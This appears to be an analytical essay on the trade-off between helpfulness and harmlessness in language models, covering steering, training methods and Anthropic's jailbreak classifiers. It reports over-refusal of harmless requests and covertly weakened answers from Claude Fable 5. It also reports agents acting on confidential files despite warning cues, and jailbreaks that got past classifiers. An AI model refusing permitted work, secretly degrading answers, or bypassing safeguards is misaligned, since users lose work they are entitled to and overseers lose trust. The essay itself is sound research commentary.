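Ordinary steering remained the safest option. With it, the model answered harmful requests half as often as with OPIUM, but it also gave 23 fewer full answers per hundred harmless requests. Someone who cared mainly about preventing harm might still prefer ordinary steering, so there was still a choice to make between the two vectors despite the joint gain over the unsteered model.

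OPIUM did less well on Llama 3.1 8B. The unsteered model fully answered 43.7% of harmless requests, compared with 41.0% under OPIUM and 39.0% under ordinary steering. For harmful requests, the figures were 25.3%, 20.3% and 15.3%, in the same order. OPIUM was about halfway between the other two on both measures, and an ordinary steering vector at half strength might have given similar results. Aravindan and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would show whether OPIUM is better than simply steering less.

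### Better judgement in a new version, spent on acting more

New model versions can improve judgement more than prompts or steering can, since a developer can change everything about the model. On the 850 requests that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for the open models, d' was 2.35 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.94 for the newer Qwen3.6-35B, which is about half the size. With balanced thresholds, that increase would reduce both error rates from 12% to 7%.

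Retraining may also make judgement worse. Llama 3.3 70B had a d' of 2.29, but the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from a Llama of that size had the lowest score of all, 0.98. Some of this drop may come from the test, because Gupta and Tanwisuth cut replies off after 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which could hide a refusal that came after long reasoning.

*AgentAbstain* gives both d' and c for successive versions, which makes it possible to work out how each kind of error changed.

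| Change of version | d' | c | Wrongful abstentions | Missed abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 1.39 to 1.20 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 23% to 24% | 26% to 32% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.37 to 1.78 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 21% to 9% | 29% to 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 1.27 to 1.32 | 0.49 to 0.76 | 13% to 8% | 44% to 54% |

GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at telling when to act, but it also needed more evidence before it would stop. Wrongful abstentions fell by more than half, while correct abstentions fell from about 71% to 66%. With the same judgement and a lower threshold (c), GPT-5.5 could have reduced wrongful abstentions to 11% and kept correct abstentions at about 71%. At any c from about 0 to 0.3, it would have made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.4. Its actual c was 0.47, high enough that it missed more of the cases in which it should have stopped, despite its better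 judgement.

DeepSeek's two versions also differed in how readily they acted, but their judgement was almost the same. AgentAbstain suggests that training that rewards action would produce this pattern. Wrongful abstentions fell for DeepSeek too, so a developer who measured only those would see progress in both cases. But a rise in DeepSeek's missed abstentions offset nearly all of its progress.

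The changes aren't always improvements. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on both kinds of error, although their d' values are uncertain enough that the true values may not differ. The rise in d' from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is better supported. The 95% intervals for d' overlap only slightly (1.16 to 1.60 and 1.55 to 2.06), and those for c don't overlap.

Better judgement had a different effect in a comparison of two Gemini models, where nearly all the improvement was in stopping when necessary. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and newer model than Gemini 3 Flash, had a higher d' (2.06, compared with 1.49) and a lower c. Both abstained wrongly on between 5% and 6% of tasks, but Pro missed only 32% of the cases in which it should have stopped, while Flash missed 54%.

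These agents were still far from any plausible limit. Each pair of tasks was designed so that a careful agent could find the reason to stop, either in the instructions or with its tools. Missing information therefore can't explain most of the errors, and further joint gains should be possible. But developers may not use that room to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness, as GPT-5.5 illustrates.

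### Do models use what they know?

A low d' may mean that a model can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it can but its refusals don't reflect this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone can't distinguish these two cases, which need opposite remedies. The first calls for more or better safety data, while the second calls for repairing the way the model's assessment affects its behaviour, which could produce a joint gain without any new information.

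Refusals that change with the wording are one sign of the second problem. Anonto and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of harmless test prompts. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted, and scored how badly the decisions conflicted, based on the wording and the model's word predictions. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same false refusal rate can differ greatly in how much of it comes from inconsistency.

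Mistral's refusals were more consistent across similar prompts when the prompts looked risky than when they looked safe, which suggests that many refusals of safe-looking prompts were avoidable. This evidence is limited because the similar prompts were not always rewordings of the refused one, and because the team identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". All the prompts were harmless, so the study can't show whether a more consistent Mistral would also have refused harmful requests more often.

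AgentAbstain found a related problem in agents. In some of its tasks, the reason to stop appears only in the result of a tool the agent uses. The team located that point in each run and found that in 74% of the failures, the agent went ahead after receiving the information. Receiving information doesn't prove that a model recognised its importance, but in some cases the model's output acknowledged it. For example, GPT-5.4's output described one file as confidential and under embargo, but the model then analysed the file's contents.

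Studies of activations give more direct evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified one direction for how harmful a request is and another for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its assessment of harm. The paper also found that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally assesses as harmless. This helps to explain why the eleven refusal directions were so unselective, if they act mostly on the decision to refuse rather than on the assessment of harm.

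Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what a model's refusals depend on. The main experiment used the open model OLMo 3 and 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request in a pair to the other and measured how much this changed its refusals and moral judgements. Copying a single signal for harm had some effect on both. Copying progressively more of the model's representation of right and wrong kept changing its moral judgements but had little further effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow sense of harm, although the model represents much more about the morality of a request.

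That causal result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters and may not generalize. In a less thorough comparison, refusals in Llama 3.1 8B did draw on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. The result also doesn't show that OLMo would make fewer errors if its refusals used more of the moral content it represents. That might help it classify killing a Python process as harmless, but it might not help when the harm depends on technical details.

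Zhao and colleagues tested whether the unused information has practical value by building a detector that uses the model's own harmfulness signal to flag unsafe requests. They report that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to screen requests, on several kinds of disguised harmful request, and that it can reduce over-refusals. This is good evidence that some false refusals and misses come from poor use of information the model already has, as those who blame crude methods would expect. But the detector still needs a cut-off, and it would give the shopkeeper and the thief the same harm score, because their identical requests produce identical activations.

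## Can training reach both aims at once?

Training can change a model far more than a prompt or a steering vector can, so it is the most likely source of large joint gains. Safe-completion training produced some of these gains in OpenAI's models. Academic researchers have tried other methods on small open models. Several of these methods improved the balance between the two kinds of error, but fewer reduced both.

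### A downward line that was not the frontier

One experiment found hardly any joint gains and produced the downward line mentioned earlier. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to act as agents. DPO uses pairs of outputs for the same task and adjusts the model to make the preferred output more likely and the other less likely.

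The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 jobs in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Most are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and updated the patient's record. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead. On scales from 0 to 3, guessing scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while asking scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. These scores differ from miss rates and false refusal rates but involve a similar conflict between acting and holding back.

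Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 versions of various models. Two of those models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, graded every attempt, and the training pairs came from these attempts. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, using the grader that had not supplied its training scores. The table shows results for the training setting that allowed larger changes, averaged over the four models and two graders. Plaut also tested GPT-5.1 on all 144 tasks without training it.

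| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 2.54 | 2.35 |

Safety training raised safety by about a point and lowered helpfulness by about 0.7 points. Later helpfulness training reversed little of this. Plaut calculates that 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Across all training methods, the changes in the two scores fell near a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). Training for both aims together only produced another point near that line. Of the 80 combinations of model, training and grader, 10 beat the starting model on both scores, but none of those 10 raised helpfulness by more than 0.15 points.

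In March 2026, the paper's abstract called this line a "Pareto frontier". It wasn't one, since one grader scored GPT-5.1 above the untrained Qwen 2.5 7B on both helpfulness (2.60 against 2.17) and safety (2.51 against 1.47). Plaut's training data included GPT-5.1's attempts. The August version calls the line a correlation instead.

Small models may have a lower frontier than GPT-5.1, but GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, also scored 2.44 and 2.24 with the same grader. The behaviour that scores well is also simple. The agent uses its tools to find out what is missing, then acts safely or gives the user clear options.

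Plaut leaves open whether joint training failed to produce this behaviour because of a general limitation of DPO, too little data, a fundamental interaction between the two aims, or something else. The joint training sets had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the grader, compared with 10,000 to 13,400 in the single-aim sets. Plaut partly compensated by making three passes through the joint data instead of one, but says this is no substitute for more data.

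The rule for choosing pairs may have mattered as much as their number. For joint training, Plaut averaged each attempt's two scores and kept only pairs whose averages were at least 2 points apart. An ideal attempt scores 3 on both, for an average of 3. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a successful but unsafe attempt scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. These attempts average between 1.5 and 2, too close to 3 to be paired with an ideal attempt. The joint data would therefore have left out most comparisons between an ideal attempt and either a refusal or an unsafe success, which are the comparisons most likely to teach a model to avoid both.

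The table also shows that training for helpfulness alone left average helpfulness unchanged, so the safety gains may have lasted simply because this training was too weak to undo them. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

### Harmless words that become cues for refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes false refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes harmless phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts too.

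To test this, the team had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm while changing nothing else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from the cabinet legally and securely. The team then trained a version of Llama 3 with most refusals already removed. It refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before this training, and all of them after training only on harmful requests paired with refusals. Giving 80% of the weight to harmless examples reduced this to 71%. With looser rewrites that dropped details such as the cabinet, the figure was 45%. All the rewritten requests were harmless, so this is good evidence that refusal training creates false refusals, and more of them for requests that resemble the harmful training data.

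The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer the harmless rewrites. The team compared training on 248 such examples with training on about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Both models also trained on the same harmful requests. The table shows the results on JailbreakBench, which has matching sets of harmful and harmless requests. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates, counting zero misses as half a miss in 100.

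| Version of Llama 3 | False refusals | Misses | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Trained with general instructions | 96% | 0% | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Trained with harmless rewrites | 56% | 3% | 1.7 | −1.0 |

Training with the rewrites did not produce a joint gain over either alternative. Compared with the starting model, misses fell by 77 points but false refusals rose by 46. Compared with training on general instructions, false refusals fell by 40 points but misses rose by 3. Yet d' was higher than in both, meaning the model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the usual assumption of equal spreads holds, the model could have kept false refusals at 10% and reduced misses to about 33% with a less strict threshold for refusing. The training made a joint gain possible, but it also made the model much more likely to refuse.

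The paper reports that its method brought refusals below their starting level. But in its results for this model and a similar version of Qwen 2.5, refusals did not fall on any of the five harmless test sets. The method came closer to a joint gain with Llama 2, which still had its original safety training. False refusals on JailbreakBench fell from 56% to 39%, and misses fell from 36% to 5% in a test that forced the model to begin its reply as if it were complying. However, refusals rose on the other four harmless sets.

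The choice of rewrites also involved a trade-off. When the team trained the Llama 3 version on looser rewrites, false refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%, while misses on a set of harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. The loosest rewrites did worse than these on both measures, at 60% and 4.2%.

### When learning to refuse spills over

A model may learn to refuse harmless requests even when it is trained on examples that answer them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the small updates that each training example makes to a model's parameters. Refusals tend to be alike, so the updates from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers vary more, so their updates are more scattered.

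Take a harmless request that looks harmful. Let h be the combined update from the harmful examples, r the update that would make the model more likely to refuse this request, and a the update that would make it more likely to answer. The model's leaning towards refusal is the logarithm of the probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small step of size η in the direction h changes this leaning by about

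η(r·h − a·h).

The products measure how closely the updates' directions match. If h is closer to r than to a, learning to refuse harmful requests also pushes the model towards refusing the harmless one. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B. They also plotted the model's activations, and harmful and harmless-but-alarming requests looked separate in a middle layer but overlapped more in later ones. Two-dimensional plots are weak evidence, but this would fit the earlier finding that refusals don't depend on everything a model represents about a request.

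Their training method, GOAL, removes the part of each borderline example's update that lies along the main directions of the harmful updates. It also trains the model to represent harmful and borderline requests more differently. The training set had only 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 plainly harmless and 100 borderline. The table compares GOAL with ordinary training on examples chosen in the same way. OKTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests. The last two columns show unsafe answers to JailbreakBench and to a combination of four other sets of harmful requests.

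| Model | Training | False refusals, OKTest | False refusals, OR-Bench | Unsafe, JailbreakBench | Unsafe, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | None | 36% | 38% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Ordinary | 25% | 42% | 4% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 7B | GOAL | 13% | 30% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 24% | 74% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 8% | 34% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | GOAL | 3% | 23% | 4% | 1.4% |
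| Llama 2 13B | None | 28% | 80% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | Ordinary | 6% | 41% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | GOAL | 3% | 27% | 3% | 0.2% |

Gemma showed a clear joint gain over the starting model. False refusals fell on all five harmless test sets that Chen and colleagues used, and unsafe answers fell on both harmful ones. For the larger Llama, false refusals fell sharply while safety stayed the same or improved by one request in 100. For the smaller Llama, false refusals also fell by a large amount, but unsafe answers rose slightly on one of the two harmful test sets. Both Llama models gave very few unsafe answers to begin with, so these tests left almost no room for a joint gain.

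In the Llama models, ordinary training achieved most of the reduction in false refusals, so the examples mattered more than adjusting the updates. The extra steps made more difference for Gemma. Its false refusal rate on OKTest was 25% with ordinary training, 15% with adjusted updates, 18% with separated representations, and 13% with both. GOAL doesn't change the updates from harmful examples, because weakening them might make the model less safe. It therefore doesn't directly test whether those updates cause false refusals.

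The table also casts doubt on a result from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, which reports that Llama 2 7B refused only 5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before training. That team identified refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge the replies. If the keyword method missed most of the original refusals, the increase to 55% after training may be much smaller than it looks or may not be real.

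### Conflict inside a reward model

Many training methods rely on a reward model to score replies, and the two aims may already conflict in that model. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained for both often did worse on each aim than the models trained for that aim alone. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, the mixed models correctly preferred a refusal 86% of the time, compared with 99% for the harmlessness models. On the safe questions, they correctly preferred an answer 64% of the time, compared with 91% for the helpfulness models.

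This comparison makes mixed training look worse than it was. The helpfulness specialists nearly always preferred an answer, so they got only 12% of the unsafe questions right. Their d' was about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for the harmlessness specialists and 1.4 for the mixed models. The mixed models would have needed a d' of about 3.6 to match both specialists at once. Mixed training greatly improved the models' judgement on these questions, even though they scored lower on each half of the test than the specialists in that half.

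The better evidence of conflict comes from the models' neurons. About half of the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova linked to either aim were linked to both, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons lowered the mixed models' accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons linked to only one aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

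The researchers then copied activity from each specialist into the shared neurons of the mixed models. They measured whether the two specialists changed the results in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). Agreement was −0.5 on harmlessness tests, which suggests a real conflict, but only −0.04 on helpfulness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova did not use the reward models to train chatbots, so it isn't clear how much this conflict would affect a chatbot's refusals.

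### Ranking helpful answers by whether they are safe

If one score represents both aims poorly, developers can judge the aims separately and decide how to combine them. OpenAI's safe-completion training does this by multiplying two scores. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that needs no reward model during training. It uses pairs of answers labelled for which is more helpful and whether each is safe. Each pair gets a target for how strongly training should favour the more helpful answer, and a negative target means training should favour the less helpful one.

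| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

Helpfulness therefore counts in an answer's favour only if the answer is safe. When both answers are unsafe, the model learns to prefer the less useful one, which would give a malicious user less help.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters whose preference training had covered only helpfulness. They trained it on 1,500 harmful prompts that it had previously answered harmfully. The share of harmful outputs in their tests fell from 37% to 11%, while Zephyr's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 11.0 to 14.4. But three rival methods also improved both results when used with the same prompts. Ordinary DPO, for example, reduced harmful outputs to 26% and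 raised the helpfulness score to 13.1. Any reasonable method could evidently have achieved much of the gain, because Zephyr's preference training had not yet covered safety.

AlpacaEval consists of general instructions, so it doesn't measure false refusals of borderline requests. A model could write better answers to ordinary questions and still refuse more harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The experiment shows a joint gain in general helpfulness and safety, but not necessarily a reduction in both kinds of error defined at the start.

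In a separate experiment, the team trained an earlier version of the same model, Mistral 7B, on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. Their method gave 5% harmful outputs and a helpfulness score of 13.3, while ordinary DPO on the mixed data gave 60% and 14.7. DPO on safety data alone gave 3% and 4.3. The new method had a much better balance than either, though each beat it on one measure. In a variant of the method, drawing examples from the two datasets at random instead of in equal numbers raised helpfulness from 12.8 to 15.6, but also raised harmful outputs from 7% to 11%.

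### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so training can shape the reasoning as well as the answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The reasoning usually stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that reasoning like this often just confirms a decision the model has already made. A model that never considers what a harmful answer would involve may refuse an ambiguous request without finding its harmless meaning.

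On harmful prompts, their method therefore gives higher rewards for more harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and for safer answers. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. In one example, the trained model works through a blackmail plan in its reasoning, then declines to help in its answer.

Applying each reward only to its own part of the response mattered. When Kim and Kumar instead applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

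They tested the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, on harmful prompts disguised by automated attacks and on harmless prompts from three sets, including XSTest. They combined the share of attacks that failed, S, and the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse, C, into one score:

√[(S² + C²)/2].

SEAR scored 0.930. The same training without a reward for harmful reasoning gave 0.892, and adding that reward to the whole response gave 0.910. An earlier model with 7 billion parameters, more than four times as large as SEAR, scored 0.909.

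A higher combined score doesn't guarantee fewer errors of both kinds. A model that stopped 95% of attacks and answered 83% of harmless prompts would score 0.892, while one with 93% on both would score 0.930 despite letting through more attacks. The formula also favours lopsided results, so a model that refused everything would score 0.71, the same as one with 71% on both measures. Kim and Kumar show the separate rates only as points on a plot, and they compare SEAR with other models and training methods, not with the model SEAR's training started from. The combined scores suggest that SEAR balances the two aims better than rival methods, but they don't establish that it improved on the starting model in both.

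Some evidence suggests that the model learned to recover from harmful reasoning. When Kim and Kumar started its reasoning with harmful text written by another model, its answers scored 0.90 for safety on one set of prompts. The version without a reward for harmful reasoning scored 0.87, and an untreated Qwen model of similar size scored 0.61. But these scores cover only the final answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning may find harmful assistance there, and a developer who counted that as a failure could judge the method differently.

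### What one method can show about the frontier

GOAL used a modest number of well-chosen examples to show that Gemma was inside the frontier. If a method beats a rival on both errors, the rival was inside the frontier too, even if neither method improves on the starting model in both respects. In each case, the new pair of error rates is known to be attainable, so the frontier is at least that good.

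A failure to improve both aims is much harder to interpret than a success. The failure in Plaut's joint training could be due to the method, the amount of data or the choice of pairs, even if there is no lasting conflict between safety and helpfulness. Trade-offs also remained when researchers changed the mix of data or the wording of the rewrites. For the same reason, those results show how the methods behave but don't establish where the frontier is.

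The successes also don't show that progress can continue until both errors disappear. Gemma began with many false refusals and a fair number of unsafe answers, and Zephyr's preference training had ignored safety. A stronger test would start with one of the best current models and try several different methods, each with plenty of examples of behaviour that is both safe and helpful. If all the methods stopped improving at similar error rates, a weakness in any one of them would be an unlikely explanation.

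## Whether deployed safety filters still face a choice of threshold

In the training experiments, a model's readiness to refuse was mostly a by-product of the method, but with a safety classifier the developer sets it directly. The classifier is a separate model that scores requests, answers or both for how likely they are to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a cut-off. The developer has to choose that cut-off and can change it without retraining anything. If there is still a trade-off between blocking harmless content and letting harmful content through, it should be easy to see here. Anthropic has published figures for several of its filters, some of them from real traffic.

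### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The team mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every harmful question in a subject. They wrote a "constitution" that listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds, and the team trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input. The other rescores the answer as the model writes it and stops it if the score goes above the threshold.

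The prototype had very cautious cut-offs. In over 3,000 hours of attempts, 183 active testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude users. An improved version refused about 1.74% and let through fewer attacks in a sample of the testers' attempts. This was a joint gain, but the comparison favours the newer version because the testers had designed their attacks to beat the prototype.

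The team reset both of the system's cut-offs, so some of the gain may have come from balancing them better, as in the earlier example of chemistry and hacking questions. The team had also greatly expanded the list of permitted content and varied the training examples more. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of better classification by holding false alarms at a fixed rate. At that rate, classifiers that were larger or trained on more data generally caught more jailbreaks.

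The best-known figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that this version reduced the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7% more compute to run. In the random sample of 5,000 conversations used to measure refusals, that is about 19 more than the same model made without the filter. The difference could be chance, though Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. Adding the filter was a very good trade, but not a joint gain, since nothing suggests that it reduced false refusals.

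The team chose the cut-offs by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals in longer conversations, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, the filter could add at most 5 percentage points. The limits reflected the team's judgement of how many false refusals users would tolerate.

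In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the filter, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

### A cheap screen before a costly one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This helps because some answers look harmless until one knows the question. The new classifier took 50% more compute than the older filter, so the team added a low-compute first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

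In the final system, the first stage is a probe that calculates a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. The model already computes these to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

The first stage has its own threshold, but this one trades errors against compute. Lowering it sends more exchanges to the larger classifier, which uses more compute but makes harmful exchanges less likely to get past the probe. Lowering it does not by itself cause any refusals.

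The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the older filter | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
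| Two stages | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final system's extra compute at about 1%. It also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% is the increase in refusals caused by a filter for chemical weapons in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries refused over a month of traffic by a filter that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts every refused query, including any that were harmful. The rebuilt older filter is a closer comparison, and against it refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

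The final system did better than the older filter on both types of error and on cost, but the evidence on attacks is weak. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older filter and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older filter's rate, they would have found three or four in the final system, so the difference could be due to chance. The final system also refused more traffic than the two intermediate systems and had a lower rate of vulnerabilities, as we would expect from a stricter threshold, but chance could explain that difference too.

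A further experiment gives better evidence that the curve itself moved. The team set several filters to refuse exactly 0.1% of WildChat and ran them on about 7,000 stored attempts to get information about weapons. At this shared refusal rate, the probe and the larger classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each supplied some evidence that the other lacked. Combining such evidence raises d', as the earlier formula implies, but Anthropic still chose the 0.1% refusal rate.

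### Claude Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

These filters covered a narrow subject, but in June 2026 Anthropic applied the same approach much more broadly when it released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models are the same underlying system. Fable 5 has more filters than Mythos 5 and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 was at first available only to selected organisations. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. The filters also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor.

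Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Its main reasons were that the model's abilities could help people carry out serious attacks and that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release for everyone. Anthropic also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better than a refusal. If so, each false alarm does less harm, and the best threshold is stricter than it would be for a filter that simply refuses.

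The company reported that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false refusal rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief nevertheless took it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said that legitimate security prompts triggered the filters significantly more often in the practitioner's own tests. A higher rate in those tests is quite possible, since security specialists send far more borderline requests than the average user. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the fallbacks can also distort outside tests of the model's abilities.

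This 5% is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's filters had become a hundred times worse. The 5% counts sessions, which can contain many queries, while the 0.05% counts individual queries. The filters also had different targets. Earlier ones blocked a narrow selection of queries related to biological weapons, whereas Fable 5's blocked most requests about biology and chemistry.

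In one automated test published by Anthropic, attempts to get help with simple offensive tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, as SC Media reported. Fable 5 almost certainly blocked more harmless requests too. The published figures don't show how much of the difference between the models came from better classifiers and how much from a stricter threshold or a broader definition.

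### The safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with one restriction that it applied without notifying users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

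Researchers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety, objected within hours. The company soon said it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its filters.

The two error rates don't measure this kind of harm. A user who sees a refusal can reword the request, complain or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Hidden false alarms are also harder for the developer to correct, because users don't notice them and so can't report them. However, a hidden filter presumably gives less feedback to people trying to get around it. Anthropic changed its mind about secrecy but kept the restriction. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*,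 still lists a narrow set of AI development tasks that cause a visible switch to another model.

### A stricter filter after a bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

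This looks like an ordinary trade-off, but a stricter threshold may not fully explain it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which may have improved in some ways and got worse in others. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase in false alarms, so we can't calculate whether d' rose or fell.

It is also unclear how many of the newly blocked answers were dangerous. Anthropic found that the reported technique had produced only routine defensive work, which several less capable models could also do. By that account, the new filter may have prevented little harm. But the company had lost its new product for more than two weeks over an incident it considered minor. When developers decide how bad a miss is, they may have to consider how governments will react as well as the harm to victims.

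In the same announcement, Anthropic says it sets its classifiers' threshold to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these requests the safety margin, and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Antipov (2026), in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), reported user complaints that the redeployed model blocked programmers' requests that posed no real threat. According to Goldman, even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, had called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

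In July, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what the cybersecurity filters should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, developing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
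| Benign | Debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

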